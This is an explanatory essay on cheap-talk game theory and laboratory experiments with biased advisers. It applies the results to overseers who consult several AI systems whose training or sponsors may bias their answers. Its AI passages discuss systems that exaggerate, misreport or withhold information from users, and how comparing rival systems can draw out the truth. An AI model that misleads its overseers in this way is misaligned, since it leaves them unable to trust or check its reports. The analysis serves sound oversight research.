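# What laboratory experiments with several biased experts show about getting the truth from several AI systems

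## The problem of learning from a biased adviser

Since the early 1980s, game theorists have studied how much a person can learn from better-informed advisers who care what that person decides. Patients depend on doctors in this way, and investors on stock analysts. People who supervise AI systems now face the same problem. Suppose an overseer, someone who relies on AI systems to judge what they cannot check alone, asks two systems whether a change to a hospital's software is safe to install. One answers yes and the other no. The code is too long for the overseer to read, and each system's training or commercial purpose may have biased its answer. Does asking more than one biased adviser bring the overseer closer to the truth?

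Economists have studied this question with mathematical models and with laboratory experiments in which volunteers, mostly students, play adviser and decision-maker for real money. Nearly all of this work grew out of a simpler case with a single adviser. The vocabulary comes from that case, which also serves as the baseline, since a second adviser is worth having only if he or she adds something to the first.

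### The basic game

The adviser (usually called the "sender" or "expert" in the papers) knows a fact called the state, often a number a computer draws at random. The receiver knows only the range of possible values and how likely each one is. The adviser sends a message, the receiver makes a decision, and both get payoffs that depend on the state and the decision. The receiver does best when the decision matches the state, while the adviser does best when it differs from the state by a certain amount in a certain direction. This difference is the adviser's bias, which the receiver knows. On a scale of 0 to 100, an adviser with a bias of 10 who sees a state of 50 wants the receiver to choose 60.

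Messages in this game cost nothing and bind nobody, and the receiver cannot check them. Economists call this cheap talk. To predict what will happen, they look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages have nothing to do with the state and the receiver ignores them. The adviser has no reason to send better messages to a receiver who ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to listen to messages that contain no information. The opposite extreme is full revelation, in which the receiver learns the state exactly. In the experiments, receiver naivety means taking messages (or silence) too much at face value given what the adviser wants.

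### How much one adviser can reveal

Crawford and Sobel worked out the one-adviser case in 1982, and Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) set out their argument in a survey of the field, *Strategic Information Transmission*. The argument begins by showing that an adviser with any constant bias, however small, cannot credibly report exact numbers when the state can take any value in a range. If the receiver believed every number, an adviser with a bias of 10 who saw 50 would report 60. A receiver who understood this would subtract 10, but then the adviser would do better to report 70, and the inflation would have no natural stopping point.

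Vaguer statements can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their game, the adviser in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. For example, suppose the state ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the receiver makes decision a and the adviser has bias b, the receiver loses (a − ω)² and the adviser loses (a − ω − b)². If the adviser reveals only whether the state is below or above some cut t, the receiver does best to choose the midpoint of the reported interval, which is t/2 for "below" and (1 + t)/2 for "above".

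Whether the arrangement holds depends on the adviser who sees a state exactly at the cut. This adviser, the boundary type, wants the decision t + b and has to find the two available decisions equally good. If the boundary type strictly preferred the higher decision, advisers who saw slightly lower states would prefer it too. They would answer "above" when the arrangement requires "below", and the receiver could no longer take the words to mean what they were supposed to mean. A strict preference for the lower decision would break the arrangement from the other side. With squared losses, indifference means that t + b lies halfway between the two decisions:

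t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, and therefore t = 1/2 − 2b.

At a bias of 0.1 the cut falls at 0.3, and at a bias of 0.2 it falls at 0.1.

On the 0 to 100 scale, with a bias of 10, the receiver chooses 15 when told "below 30" and 65 when told "above 30". An adviser who sees 30 wants 40, which is 25 away from both decisions. An adviser who sees 20 wants 30, which is much closer to 15 than to 65, and so has no reason to lie. An even split at 50 would not work, because the receiver would choose 25 or 75. An adviser who saw 45 would want 55, which is closer to 75 than to 25, and would claim that the state was above 50.

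The size of the bias limits how fine the adviser's distinctions can be. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models, gives the general rule that each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias (4b). Three intervals therefore fit only if the bias is under 1/12, and two only if it is under 1/4. Above 1/4, only babbling is possible.

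The receiver's expected loss can be calculated from the lengths of the intervals. Within an interval of length ℓ the average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state lands there with probability ℓ, so each interval contributes ℓ³/12. On the 0 to 100 scale, the total is about 308 at a bias of 10 and about 608 at a bias of 20, compared with 833 for a receiver who knows nothing and always picks 50. The adviser's message therefore reduces the expected loss less than half as much at a bias of 20 as at a bias of 10.

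The adviser also loses from the lack of trust. The adviser's expected loss equals the receiver's plus the square of the bias, so at a bias of 10 it is 408, compared with 100 under full revelation. Both players would gain if the adviser could credibly promise to be honest, but cheap talk doesn't allow such a promise. The theory also doesn't settle which equilibrium people will reach, because babbling is always an equilibrium too. The figures above are for the best equilibrium, so they show the most that the players can expect to achieve.

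### What people do with one adviser

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports the earliest direct test. States and decisions both ranged from 1 to 4, and the experimenters varied how far the two players' interests diverged. As interests diverged, messages became less informative and decisions matched states less often, though the second effect was weak between neighbouring levels of bias and clear only between distant ones. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) identifies an ambiguity in the design. A receiver who has learned nothing does equally well choosing 2 or 3. If such a receiver breaks the tie by following the message whenever it is a 2 or a 3, babbling looks the same as full revelation half the time.

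Cai and Wang therefore used the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let the receiver choose any whole number from 1 to 9, so an uninformed receiver had a single best choice, 5. The receiver earned 110 points minus ten times the size of the error raised to the power 1.4. The adviser's points followed the same formula with the bias added to the state. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer reassigned roles each round and never paired the same two people twice, so nobody could build a reputation.

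With states two units apart, an adviser with a bias of 0.5 can still reveal the state fully. When the state is 5, the adviser would like 5.5, which is closer to 5 than to 7, so claiming 7 gains nothing. At a bias of 1.2, the best equilibrium separates only {1, 3} from {5, 7, 9}, and at 2 it separates only 1 from the other states. At 4, the adviser can reveal nothing. The table compares these predictions with what happened. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

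| Bias | State and message (predicted / observed) | Message and decision (predicted / observed) | State and decision (predicted / observed) | Receiver's average points (predicted / observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
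| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

Every observed correlation falls as the bias grows, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But once the bias rules out full revelation, advisers' messages contain more information than the best equilibrium allows, and receivers rely on them more than it allows, a pattern economists call overcommunication. The last two columns show that at biases of 1.2 and 2, decisions still tracked the state a little less well than in equilibrium, because trusting receivers often met advisers who exaggerated and suspicious receivers met honest ones. At a bias of 4, receivers earned about 66 points, but could have earned nearly 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5.

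At that bias, receivers partly understood that high messages deserved less trust, but they lost points because they didn't mark them down enough. Advisers sent a 9 in 332 of 580 rounds. The average state behind a 9 was 5.96, while receivers' average decision was 6.61. Advisers often exaggerated, shifting their reports in the direction of their own bias, and sometimes by exactly its amount. In 35 of the 115 rounds in which the state was 1, they sent a 5, which is the state plus the bias. Low messages deserved more trust because few advisers had any reason to send them falsely. When an adviser sent a 1, the state was 1 in 61 percent of cases.

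Overcommunication did not decrease with practice. One group played 31 rounds at a bias of 4, and the correlation between state and message was, if anything, higher in the last six rounds (0.34) than in the first five (0.24). Cai and Wang note that players did learn in an earlier experiment by Blume and co-authors, which ran for 60 rounds and showed players a summary of everyone's play after each one. To test whether receivers were simply deferring to expertise, Cai and Wang also gave advisers a signal that was right 90 percent of the time and otherwise random, but overcommunication persisted.

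Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, found the same pattern with 60 students at the California Institute of Technology. The students played 45 rounds with states from 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. With no bias, advisers almost always reported the truth and receivers believed them. At a bias of 2 the theory predicts babbling, yet the correlations among state, message and decision stayed around 0.3. When the same two people played together throughout, the correlation between state and message rose to about 0.5, probably because they had a relationship to protect. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the game with Taiwanese participants and again found overcommunication.

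### Why people reveal more than theory allows

One explanation is that people dislike lying and will give up some money to avoid it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds this dislike to the theory. Another explanation is that advisers care what happens to the receiver. An experiment by Gneezy (2005) supports both. Participants held back from lies that would hurt the other person, and they avoided a profitable choice when it required a lie.

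The rival explanation assumes that people reason only a few steps ahead, and it does not rely on morals. The simplest adviser reports the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. An adviser one step up expects to be believed and adds the bias to the state, while a receiver one step up expects this and subtracts it. At the next step, the adviser always sends the highest message, which reveals nothing, and the receiver always chooses 5. Economists call this a level-k model, where k is the number of steps. A population that mixes these types will overcommunicate on average even though everyone is trying to earn as much as possible.

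Cai and Wang sorted the 32 participants in their 31-round session by this scheme. As advisers, two told the truth, eight added the bias, ten always sent the top message or nearly so, and four played close to the best reply to receivers' actual behaviour. The remaining eight fitted no type. Simulated play by this mixture came close to the observed correlations, but that result depended a good deal on assuming that the unclassified people told the truth half the time and acted at random otherwise. A different model, in which players hold correct beliefs but make mistakes, also fitted the correlations fairly well, so the choices alone don't show which account is right.

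The receivers' losses are evidence that a dislike of lying does not fully explain why advisers revealed extra information. If it did, and receivers knew this, receivers should have profited from that information, but in Cai and Wang's main sessions they earned less than the equilibrium payoff at every level of bias. A dislike of lying also does not explain why the two participants who told the truth in at least 80 percent of their rounds as advisers tended to believe whatever they heard as receivers.

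Wang and colleagues tracked advisers' eyes to study how they reasoned. Advisers spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true state as at those for any other state, which suggests that they had trouble imagining the position of a receiver who did not know it. Those classed as reasoning one or two steps mostly looked at the payoffs that such reasoning requires. The researchers also tested directly for guilt. At a bias of 2, the half of advisers who looked more at the receiver's payoffs were more deceptive. Their messages had a correlation of 0.55 with the true state, compared with 0.69 for the other half. The more deceptive half seem to have used the receiver's payoffs to work out what to say. However, the main design yielded usable eye data from only ten advisers, and their pupils widened more the further a message was from the truth, which fits guilt as well as mental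 effort.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested the competing explanations in one experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. An adviser learned whether a colour was blue or green, each equally likely, and could report "blue", "green" or "either" to a receiver, who then made a decision. Both wanted the same decision if the colour was blue, but if it was green, the receiver's best decision was the adviser's worst. In equilibrium the receiver ignores the message, takes a safe option and earns 50 points, but receivers in the experiment averaged 57.6.

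Most participants played in teams of two. Before choosing, they wrote to their teammates what they expected the other side to do and why, which gave Lafky and colleagues a record of their beliefs and motives. Only 7 percent of the advisers' stated beliefs matched equilibrium, in which the receiver disregards every message. But 85 percent of the advisers' messages were the ones that would pay best if their stated beliefs were correct. Coders found a concern for earnings in 95 percent of the notes and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in 6 percent.

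Much of the truth-telling happened when the colour was blue and advisers lost nothing by being honest, so the green cases are more revealing. In those cases, only 6 percent of messages were true when the adviser's best choice, given their own beliefs, was to send a different message. Another 24 percent were lies that were not the adviser's best choice either. Advisers therefore sacrificed their own interests for honesty rarely, and less often than they lied by mistake.

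To test whether advisers were honest out of concern for the receiver, the experimenters paid each person for one randomly chosen round and told that person's opponents which round it was. Advisers who cared about the receiver should have been more honest when the receiver's money was at stake. Advisers sent true messages 81 percent of the time in those rounds and 79 percent in the others. The gap was wider for messages that were both true and fully informative, at 60 percent against 49, but with 20 independent groups it could not be distinguished from chance. In a separate task, participants reported a dice roll to the experimenter and earned more for higher numbers. An individual's honesty in that task was mostly a poor guide to their honesty as an adviser.

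This is good evidence that limited reasoning drives most of the overcommunication in games like these, though the design probably favors that conclusion somewhat. Discussing a choice with a teammate encourages people to calculate, and the participants who played alone used the honest "green" more often. Advisers could also do only modest harm, and Lafky and colleagues grant that concern for others might matter again if the receiver had more at stake. Attitudes toward others can also make advice less honest. *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?* describes an experiment in which participants gave poor information even when they earned nothing extra by it, and those who deceived tended to show envious traits in another game.

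### What a second adviser has to beat

In the laboratory, even a single adviser with a large bias moves decisions in the right direction, although theory predicts babbling. Comparing two advisers with that prediction would therefore overstate what the second one adds, because it would count information the first would have given anyway. To avoid this, an experiment needs a one-adviser treatment with real people, like the control Battaglini and co-authors used.

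Comparisons between one adviser and two also need to account for how well the receiver interprets messages. In Cai and Wang's 31-round session, a receiver who believed every message could expect 58 points a round, one who ignored every message 72, and one who responded to each message in the best way, given how advisers actually behaved, 77. The actual average was about 66, so receivers could have gained about 11 points by reading their one adviser correctly, even without a second. If receivers do better with a second adviser, the gain might come from new information or only from help in discounting the first adviser properly, and comparing average payoffs cannot distinguish the two.

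The surplus of honesty also depends on who is advising. Advisers who reason two steps ahead in this game send the same message whatever they see, so a receiver would learn nothing from a population made up of them. Students at several universities were a mix of types, but other advisers may not have the same mix. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models in the same role revealed far more than the best equilibrium allows.

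## What theory predicts when there are several advisers

With a second adviser, the receiver can compare two messages. If both advisers know the state exactly and their messages differ, at least one has misreported it. The receiver often can't tell which, but still has to make a decision. Advisers who can foresee that decision will choose whether to lie based on it, so much of the theory concerns how a receiver should respond to disagreement.

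### One question, opposed biases

In 1989 the economist Thomas Gilligan and the political scientist Keith Krehbiel modelled what a legislature can learn from a committee whose members disagree. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) restates their model in a form suited to the laboratory. The state is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, which runs here from 0 to 100. Two advisers have equal and opposite biases, +b and −b. Both see the state and send their messages at the same time, and the receiver may then choose any decision.

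Suppose the receiver follows the advisers whenever their messages match. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that when the messages differ, the receiver learns nothing from them and chooses 50, the best decision for someone with no information. Either adviser can therefore cause a decision of 50 by contradicting the other.

Whether an adviser wants to provoke a clash depends on the state. If the bias is 10 and the state is 20, the adviser who wants higher decisions would like 30. The truth leads to a decision of 20, which is 10 away, and a clash leads to 50, which is 20 away, so this adviser tells the truth. The adviser who wants lower decisions would like 10 and has even less reason to provoke a clash. But at a state of 45, the first adviser would like 55, and a clash gets closer to that than the truth does. At a state of 55, the second adviser would like 45 and prefers a clash for the same reason.

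In general, one of the two advisers prefers 50 to the truth whenever the state lies within 2b of the midpoint. The receiver then learns only that the state is in this middle band, and chooses 50. The band runs from 30 to 70 at a bias of 10, and from 10 to 90 at a bias of 20. The receiver learns states outside the band exactly. Substituting the band's length, 4b, for ℓ in the single-interval formula, ℓ³/12, gives an expected loss of 16b³/3 on a scale of 0 to 1. On the scale of 0 to 100, this is about 53 at a bias of 10 and 427 at a bias of 20.

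*Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, reaches a very different result with the same players, payoffs and order of moves. It shows that the game has an equilibrium with full revelation, in which the receiver's expected loss is zero at both levels of bias.

The difference comes entirely from what the receiver believes after a clash. If both advisers always tell the truth, their messages never clash, so the usual rule for updating probabilities on evidence doesn't determine what the receiver should believe after one, and the definition of equilibrium allows any belief. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the receiver learns nothing from a clash. Krishna and Morgan make the receiver's belief depend on the two messages, so that the resulting decision never rewards the adviser who lied.

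Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give a general test that such beliefs must pass. Suppose the bias is 10, the adviser who wants higher decisions reports 60, and the other reports 50. If the state is 50, the first adviser has lied and would gain from any decision between 50 and 70. If the state is 60, the second adviser has lied and would gain from any decision between 40 and 60. To deter both lies, the receiver has to choose 40 or less, or 70 or more. The receiver can find a decision that deters both advisers for every pair of reports if the bias is no more than 25. Above that, some pairs leave no such decision.

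The receiver must also believe that this decision is the right one, which is hard when the disagreement is small. If the messages are 51 and 50, the same test rules out everything between 31 and 70. A one-point difference, which might be an honest mistake, moves the decision by almost 20. At a bias of 20, the receiver would have to choose 11 or less, or 90 or more. *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous Committee* (Krehbiel, 2001), a reply published alongside the new result, called signalling in the key Krishna-Morgan proposition "distinctly less plausible".

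The two theories also differ on whether a receiver should limit his or her own choices. Under a closed rule, the receiver can choose only between one adviser's proposal and a fixed fallback, while the other adviser comments. Under this rule, Gilligan and Krehbiel count the advisers as agreeing when their messages differ by a fixed amount, while Krishna and Morgan require the messages to be identical. The table gives the expected losses that Battaglini and colleagues calculate for two advisers, next to those for one adviser and none.

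| Advice | Receiver's choice | Loss at bias 10 | Loss at bias 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Free | 833 | 833 |
| One adviser | Free | 308 | 608 |
| Two opposed advisers, Gilligan and Krehbiel | Free | 53 | 427 |
| Two opposed advisers, Krishna and Morgan | Free | 0 | 0 |
| Two opposed advisers, Gilligan and Krehbiel | Proposal or fallback | 73 | 187 |
| Two opposed advisers, Krishna and Morgan | Proposal or fallback | 13 | 107 |

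In both theories, a second, opposed adviser makes the receiver better off than one adviser would, but the theories differ on the closed rule and the effect of bias. When the advisers have a bias of 20, the receiver does better under the closed rule with Gilligan and Krehbiel's beliefs and worse with Krishna and Morgan's. Doubling the bias multiplies the free-choice loss by eight in the first theory but has no effect in the second, up to a bias of 25. Mathematics alone doesn't determine which of these equilibria people would reach, or whether they would reach either, since babbling is still an equilibrium with two advisers.

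### Same-direction biases

Whether opposed advisers are more useful than two who share a bias depends on whether each adviser hears the other before speaking. When both speak at once and both want higher decisions than the receiver does, the receiver can get the truth by choosing the lower of the two reports. Suppose the state is 50 and one adviser reports it truthfully. If the other reports 60, the decision stays at 50, and if the other reports 40, the decision falls to 40, which is further from what both advisers want. Neither can therefore gain by lying alone, as Krishna and Morgan (2001) point out in *A Model of Expertise*. The rule also avoids the trouble with small discrepancies, because a difference of one point between the reports changes the decision by at most one point.

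The rule depends on the advisers acting separately. If both advisers had a bias of 10 and both reported 60, the receiver would choose 60, which is what each adviser wants.

Krishna and Morgan devote most of that paper to advisers who speak in turn, with the second hearing the first. No equilibrium of this game fully reveals the state. When both advisers are biased in the same direction, the receiver never does better by consulting both than by asking only the less biased one. With biases of 10 and 20, for example, the lowest expected loss is about 308, the same as with only the adviser whose bias is 10.

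Taking the lower of two reports can fail when both advisers are biased in the same direction. Suppose the state is 50 and each adviser has a bias of 10. The first can report 60. The second, after hearing this, could bring the decision back to 50 by telling the truth, but would also like 60 and so repeats it. More generally, a second adviser exposes an exaggeration only when it goes further than that adviser would like. Together, the two advisers can credibly convey no finer distinctions than the less biased one could alone. An adviser with the opposite bias has a reason to object, and Krishna and Morgan show that consulting two opposed advisers in turn always helps. If the advisers can also rebut each other, an extended debate can reveal the state fully.

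All these results assume that the advisers already know the state. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) instead models two advisers with identical interests who decide what to find out before they speak. The receiver sees which tests they choose but not the results. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, both advisers choose the same test, so their results always match, and if one of them lies, their reports conflict. The receiver doesn't know who lied but can respond with a decision that leaves either adviser worse off than telling the truth would have.

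In their example, a claim has a 45 percent chance of being true, and the advisers choose a test whose result moves that probability to either 30 or 60 percent. A single adviser would misreport the result. With two advisers, if their reports conflict, the receiver treats the probability as 40 percent and chooses a decision that neither adviser wants. Both therefore report honestly, but they have chosen the test that suits them best, and its result leaves the receiver far from certain. They would not have reported honestly on a test that settled whether the claim was true, because the decisions that are best for a fully informed receiver are the worst for these advisers. Comparing advisers can therefore make their reports honest and still leave the receiver without much of the information a better test would provide.

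### Two linked questions

When the state consists of two numbers instead of one, the receiver has more ways to use the advisers against each other. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that with at least two numbers and two advisers, full revelation is possible in almost every case, however large the biases are. The exceptions include two advisers whose biases lie along the same line.

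Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, explain the idea with two advisers and two questions. The first adviser wants the same decision as the receiver on the first question but a higher one on the second. The second adviser agrees with the receiver on the second question but wants a higher decision on the first. The receiver follows each adviser only on the question where that adviser is unbiased. Neither adviser can influence the decision they would like to distort, so neither gains from lying.

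Advisers usually have some bias on both questions. Suppose the first adviser's bias is (−45, 45), meaning that this adviser wants a decision 45 lower than the receiver's best on question one and 45 higher on question two. The second adviser's bias is (45, 45). Neither adviser is trustworthy on either question alone. But the first adviser's biases add up to zero, so this adviser has no wish to mislead the receiver about the sum of the two numbers. The second adviser's biases are equal, so this adviser has no wish to mislead the receiver about the difference between the numbers. The receiver can take the sum from the first adviser and the difference from the second, then work out both numbers.

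Let the true state be (100, 100). The first adviser adds all of their bias and says (55, 145). The second adds half of theirs and says (122.5, 122.5). The first message has the correct sum, 200, and the second has the correct difference, 0, so the receiver recovers (100, 100). In terms of the original questions, the rule is to take the midpoint of the two messages and then subtract half the gap between them on the other question, where the gap is the second adviser's number minus the first's:

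question one: (55 + 122.5)/2 − (122.5 − 145)/2 = 88.75 + 11.25 = 100

question two: (145 + 122.5)/2 − (122.5 − 55)/2 = 133.75 − 33.75 = 100

A receiver who averaged the messages would choose (88.75, 133.75), which is far from the truth on the second question. The correction works because the gap between the advisers' messages on the first question helps show how much they exaggerated on the second. Both advisers exaggerate upward on question two, so those two numbers alone don't show how far to discount them. On question one they exaggerate in opposite directions, so the distance between their messages shows their total exaggeration. The receiver doesn't need to know whether an adviser added half of the bias or all of it.

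The rule also removes the incentive to lie about the part the receiver uses. If the second adviser's message has the correct difference, the first adviser can change only the sum, which moves the decision along the line where both numbers are equal. The first adviser's favourite decision is (55, 145), about 63.6 from the truth. Inflating the sum enough to produce (110, 110) would put the decision about 65.2 from that favourite, and reducing the sum by the same amount would be just as bad.

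But the receiver must know the direction of each bias. Suppose the biases were really (−30, 50) and (50, 30), and both advisers added them in full to the same state. The messages would be (70, 150) and (150, 130), and the rule above would return (120, 100), an error of 20 on question one. Vespa and Wilson derive the correct rule for these biases. On each question, it gives the less biased adviser a weight of about 0.74, then adjusts the result by about 0.44 of the gap between the two advisers' messages on the other question. Someone who didn't know this rule would have trouble guessing it.

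### When the possible states have limits

Battaglini's construction lets the decision be any pair of numbers, but real decisions have limits. Ambrus and Takahashi show why this matters with a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would use the right-wing analyst's report to set education spending and the left-wing analyst's report to set military spending, and give healthcare the rest. The left-wing analyst could then only shift money between the military and healthcare, and has no bias between those two.

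Suppose the best division is 30 percent for education, 50 for the military and 20 for healthcare. The left-wing analyst truthfully reports 50 for the military, but the right-wing analyst says that education needs 60, so the total is 110 percent. The policymaker knows that at least one report is false but not which, and still has to choose a division that is possible. Unless that choice is bad for both analysts, one of them may gain by lying to bring it about. If the shares could total more than 100 percent, the two reports could never contradict each other, and this problem would not arise.

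Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is still possible if the biases are small compared with the range of possible states. It is enough for the two biases to add up to no more than half the greatest distance between any two states. For opposed advisers on a scale of 0 to 100, this gives the limit of 25 each. When the biases are very large, full revelation requires a possible decision that both advisers like least, which the receiver can choose whenever they contradict each other.

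In the budget example, spending everything on healthcare is such a decision. Without the healthcare option, the only choice would be how to split the budget between education and the military, and any decision that one analyst disliked would please the other. A range with a smooth edge, such as a disc, also lacks a shared worst point unless the two biases point in exactly the same direction. When full revelation is impossible, every equilibrium has ranges of states in which the decision is off by at least some fixed amount.

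But it would be absurd to spend the entire budget on healthcare because two reports differ by one percent. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also ask which equilibria respond to small discrepancies with small changes, so that an honest mistake does little damage. If a two-dimensional range has a smooth edge and the biases point in different directions, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, even when the biases are tiny. Under mild conditions, and unless the biases are completely opposed, equilibria that meet it can still convey at least a minimum amount of information however large the biases become, unlike equilibria with a single adviser on one question.

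Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, give a more encouraging answer. In their model, the receiver may be unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases, which can be arbitrarily large, and any compromise between two possible decisions is also possible. Under these conditions, if full revelation is possible, it is possible with small punishments for small discrepancies. When two reports conflict, they determine the directions in which a decision must lie to deter misreporting. If a distant decision lies in those directions, so does a nearby one on the way to it, and the receiver can choose that instead.

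They also describe the min rule, a response that works whenever full revelation is possible. It extends the idea of taking the lower of two reports to several questions. In the budget example, the policymaker would take the lower figure for education and the lower figure for the military, and give the rest to healthcare. If the analysts differ by one percentage point on education, the decision changes by about that much. Neither analyst can get more for a favoured item by lying.

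The result is consistent with the finding about smooth edges, because with known directions and a bounded range, a shared worst decision for very large biases requires a corner. The all-healthcare point of the budget is such a corner, and the min rule uses it. The test for whether full revelation is possible also concerns only the edge of the range: at the relevant points, a small nearby response must deter a small lie by either adviser. Meyer and colleagues prove that if this local test is passed, large lies can be deterred too. If the receiver is unsure about the directions of the biases, the test must hold for every possible pair of directions.

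This reply restores full revelation in some cases, but not through Battaglini's method, which requires known directions of bias and no limits on the range of possible decisions. It also doesn't change the result for opposed advisers on one question. For one question, Ambrus and Lu (2014) and Rubanov (2014) constructed equilibria that come arbitrarily close to full revelation and still hold when there is a small chance that an adviser saw a random state unrelated to the true one. But as Meyer and colleagues point out, the receiver in those equilibria may still respond to two nearly identical observations with a decision far from both.

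### Competition between misaligned AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply similar reasoning to a user who consults AI systems from several companies, none of which shares the user's interests. They prove that the user can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system, provided that some mixture of the systems' interests comes close to the user's own. Specifically, a weighted sum of the systems' payoffs, with no negative weights, plus a constant must be close to the user's payoff for every decision and every state.

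Their main illustration is a doctor who chooses between two drugs, A and B, after consulting two AI systems, each sponsored by the maker of one drug. The doctor's payoff is 1 if the patient gets the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each system's payoff is the same, plus a bonus of 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Each system therefore gets a higher payoff from its sponsor's drug, whichever one the patient needs. But the condition still holds exactly, because the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the average of the two systems' payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 1.

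It fails if the maker of drug A sponsors both systems, with bonuses of 2 and 3. Every mixture of their payoffs still favours A, because no opposing interest cancels the bonuses. Adding more systems with the same sponsor would not help.

The proof of the simplest version assumes that each system has the same information and could tell the user everything needed to make the best decision. In equilibrium, each company earns at least as much as it would by switching to such a fully informative system. Adding up these payoffs with the weights from the mixture shows that the user also does at least as well as after such a switch, apart from any error in the approximation.

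In the doctor's case, suppose A is the right drug for 60 percent of patients and neither system reveals anything useful. The doctor then always prescribes A. The system sponsored by B's maker earns 0.6 on average, but if it revealed the right drug each time it would earn 1.8, made up of 1 for correct choices and 0.8 in bonuses. It therefore has a strong reason to do so, and its rival cannot prevent that. When A's maker sponsors both systems, each would earn less by revealing the right drug, so it is an equilibrium for both to reveal nothing.

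Advisers with opposed biases on a single question also meet the condition. If their biases are b and −b, the average of their losses, (a − ω − b)² and (a − ω + b)², is (a − ω)² + b², which is the receiver's own loss plus a constant. Two advisers with biases of 10 and 20 in the same direction do not meet it, and neither do the two advisers with biases of (−45, 45) and (45, 45), since both want the second number to be higher. Cheap talk can still lead to full revelation in both cases, so the condition of Collina and colleagues is stricter in this respect. But where it holds, their result covers every equilibrium of their game, whereas the cheap-talk results show only that a good equilibrium exists.

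Such a strong result is possible only because each company has to commit in advance to how its system will respond in any conversation, and the user has to know these rules and respond to them in the best way. In a cheap-talk game, by contrast, an adviser learns the state first and then says whatever seems most profitable. Collina and colleagues compare commitment to fixing a model's weights and releasing it. The comparison is reasonable if the model stays the same long enough for users to learn how it behaves, but less convincing if the company can change the model without users noticing, or if users cannot work out how its answers relate to the truth.

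Two further versions relax other assumptions. In one, the user honestly reports their current expectations during the conversation and chooses better options more often than worse ones, but does not always choose the best. The user still does nearly as well as with an aligned system, as long as that system could have conveyed the approximate value of each option. In the other, the user tests all the systems, works out how well each would serve them on average, and then relies only on the best. This needs no assumption about how the information is distributed, but the user must measure how good the resulting decisions are, which an overseer who cannot check the answers even afterwards would struggle to do.

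Collina and colleagues also tested whether the mixture condition is realistic. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and used its answers to represent a human's values. They then had a model rephrase the original instructions 100 times, creating up to 100 slightly different AI judges, and compared the best single judge with the best mixture. They ran a similar test with films, using average human ratings as the target, and another with survey answers from people and language models. In all three tests, the best mixture was substantially closer to the target than any single AI system.

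These tests support the idea that different errors can cancel out, but in the first two, the differences come from rewording one prompt. This resembles the favourable case in which developers aim at the right target and miss it in random directions. Companies with a shared commercial interest might not miss it randomly. The mixtures also show only that the condition can hold, not that competition would lead companies to serve users well. To study the effect of competition, Collina and colleagues simulated a version of the game in which the user picks the single best system. In equilibrium, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and sometimes much better, but the players were computed strategies, not real companies or users.

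Most AI systems serve many people with different aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to this situation in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In their model, each user chooses one provider. They assume that each provider's interests divide into a separate part for each user, and that for each user, some mixture of the providers' parts comes close to that user's interests. If providers can offer each user a different system, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned system that had only the information all providers share.

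This guarantee no longer holds if each provider must offer everyone the same system. For example, two rival firms might face the same decision, with each of two AI providers allied to one of them. A provider gains 1 when its ally decides correctly and loses 2 when the rival firm does. With personalised systems, each provider would inform its ally. If each provider had to offer both firms the same system, any useful information would reach both, and the provider would lose more from the rival's correct decision than it gained from its ally's. Both providers may therefore stay silent and leave both firms uninformed.

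A stricter condition, together with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee for public systems. It requires the interests of some providers to be close to mixtures of the users' interests. When someone with unusual preferences joins, existing users keep their guarantees if the systems are personalised but can lose them if the system is public. Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. They found that the weaker condition held approximately, and more closely as the number of models grew, though some groups remained harder to match than others. Errors under the stricter condition were roughly 40 percent larger.

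## Experiments with two advisers on a single question

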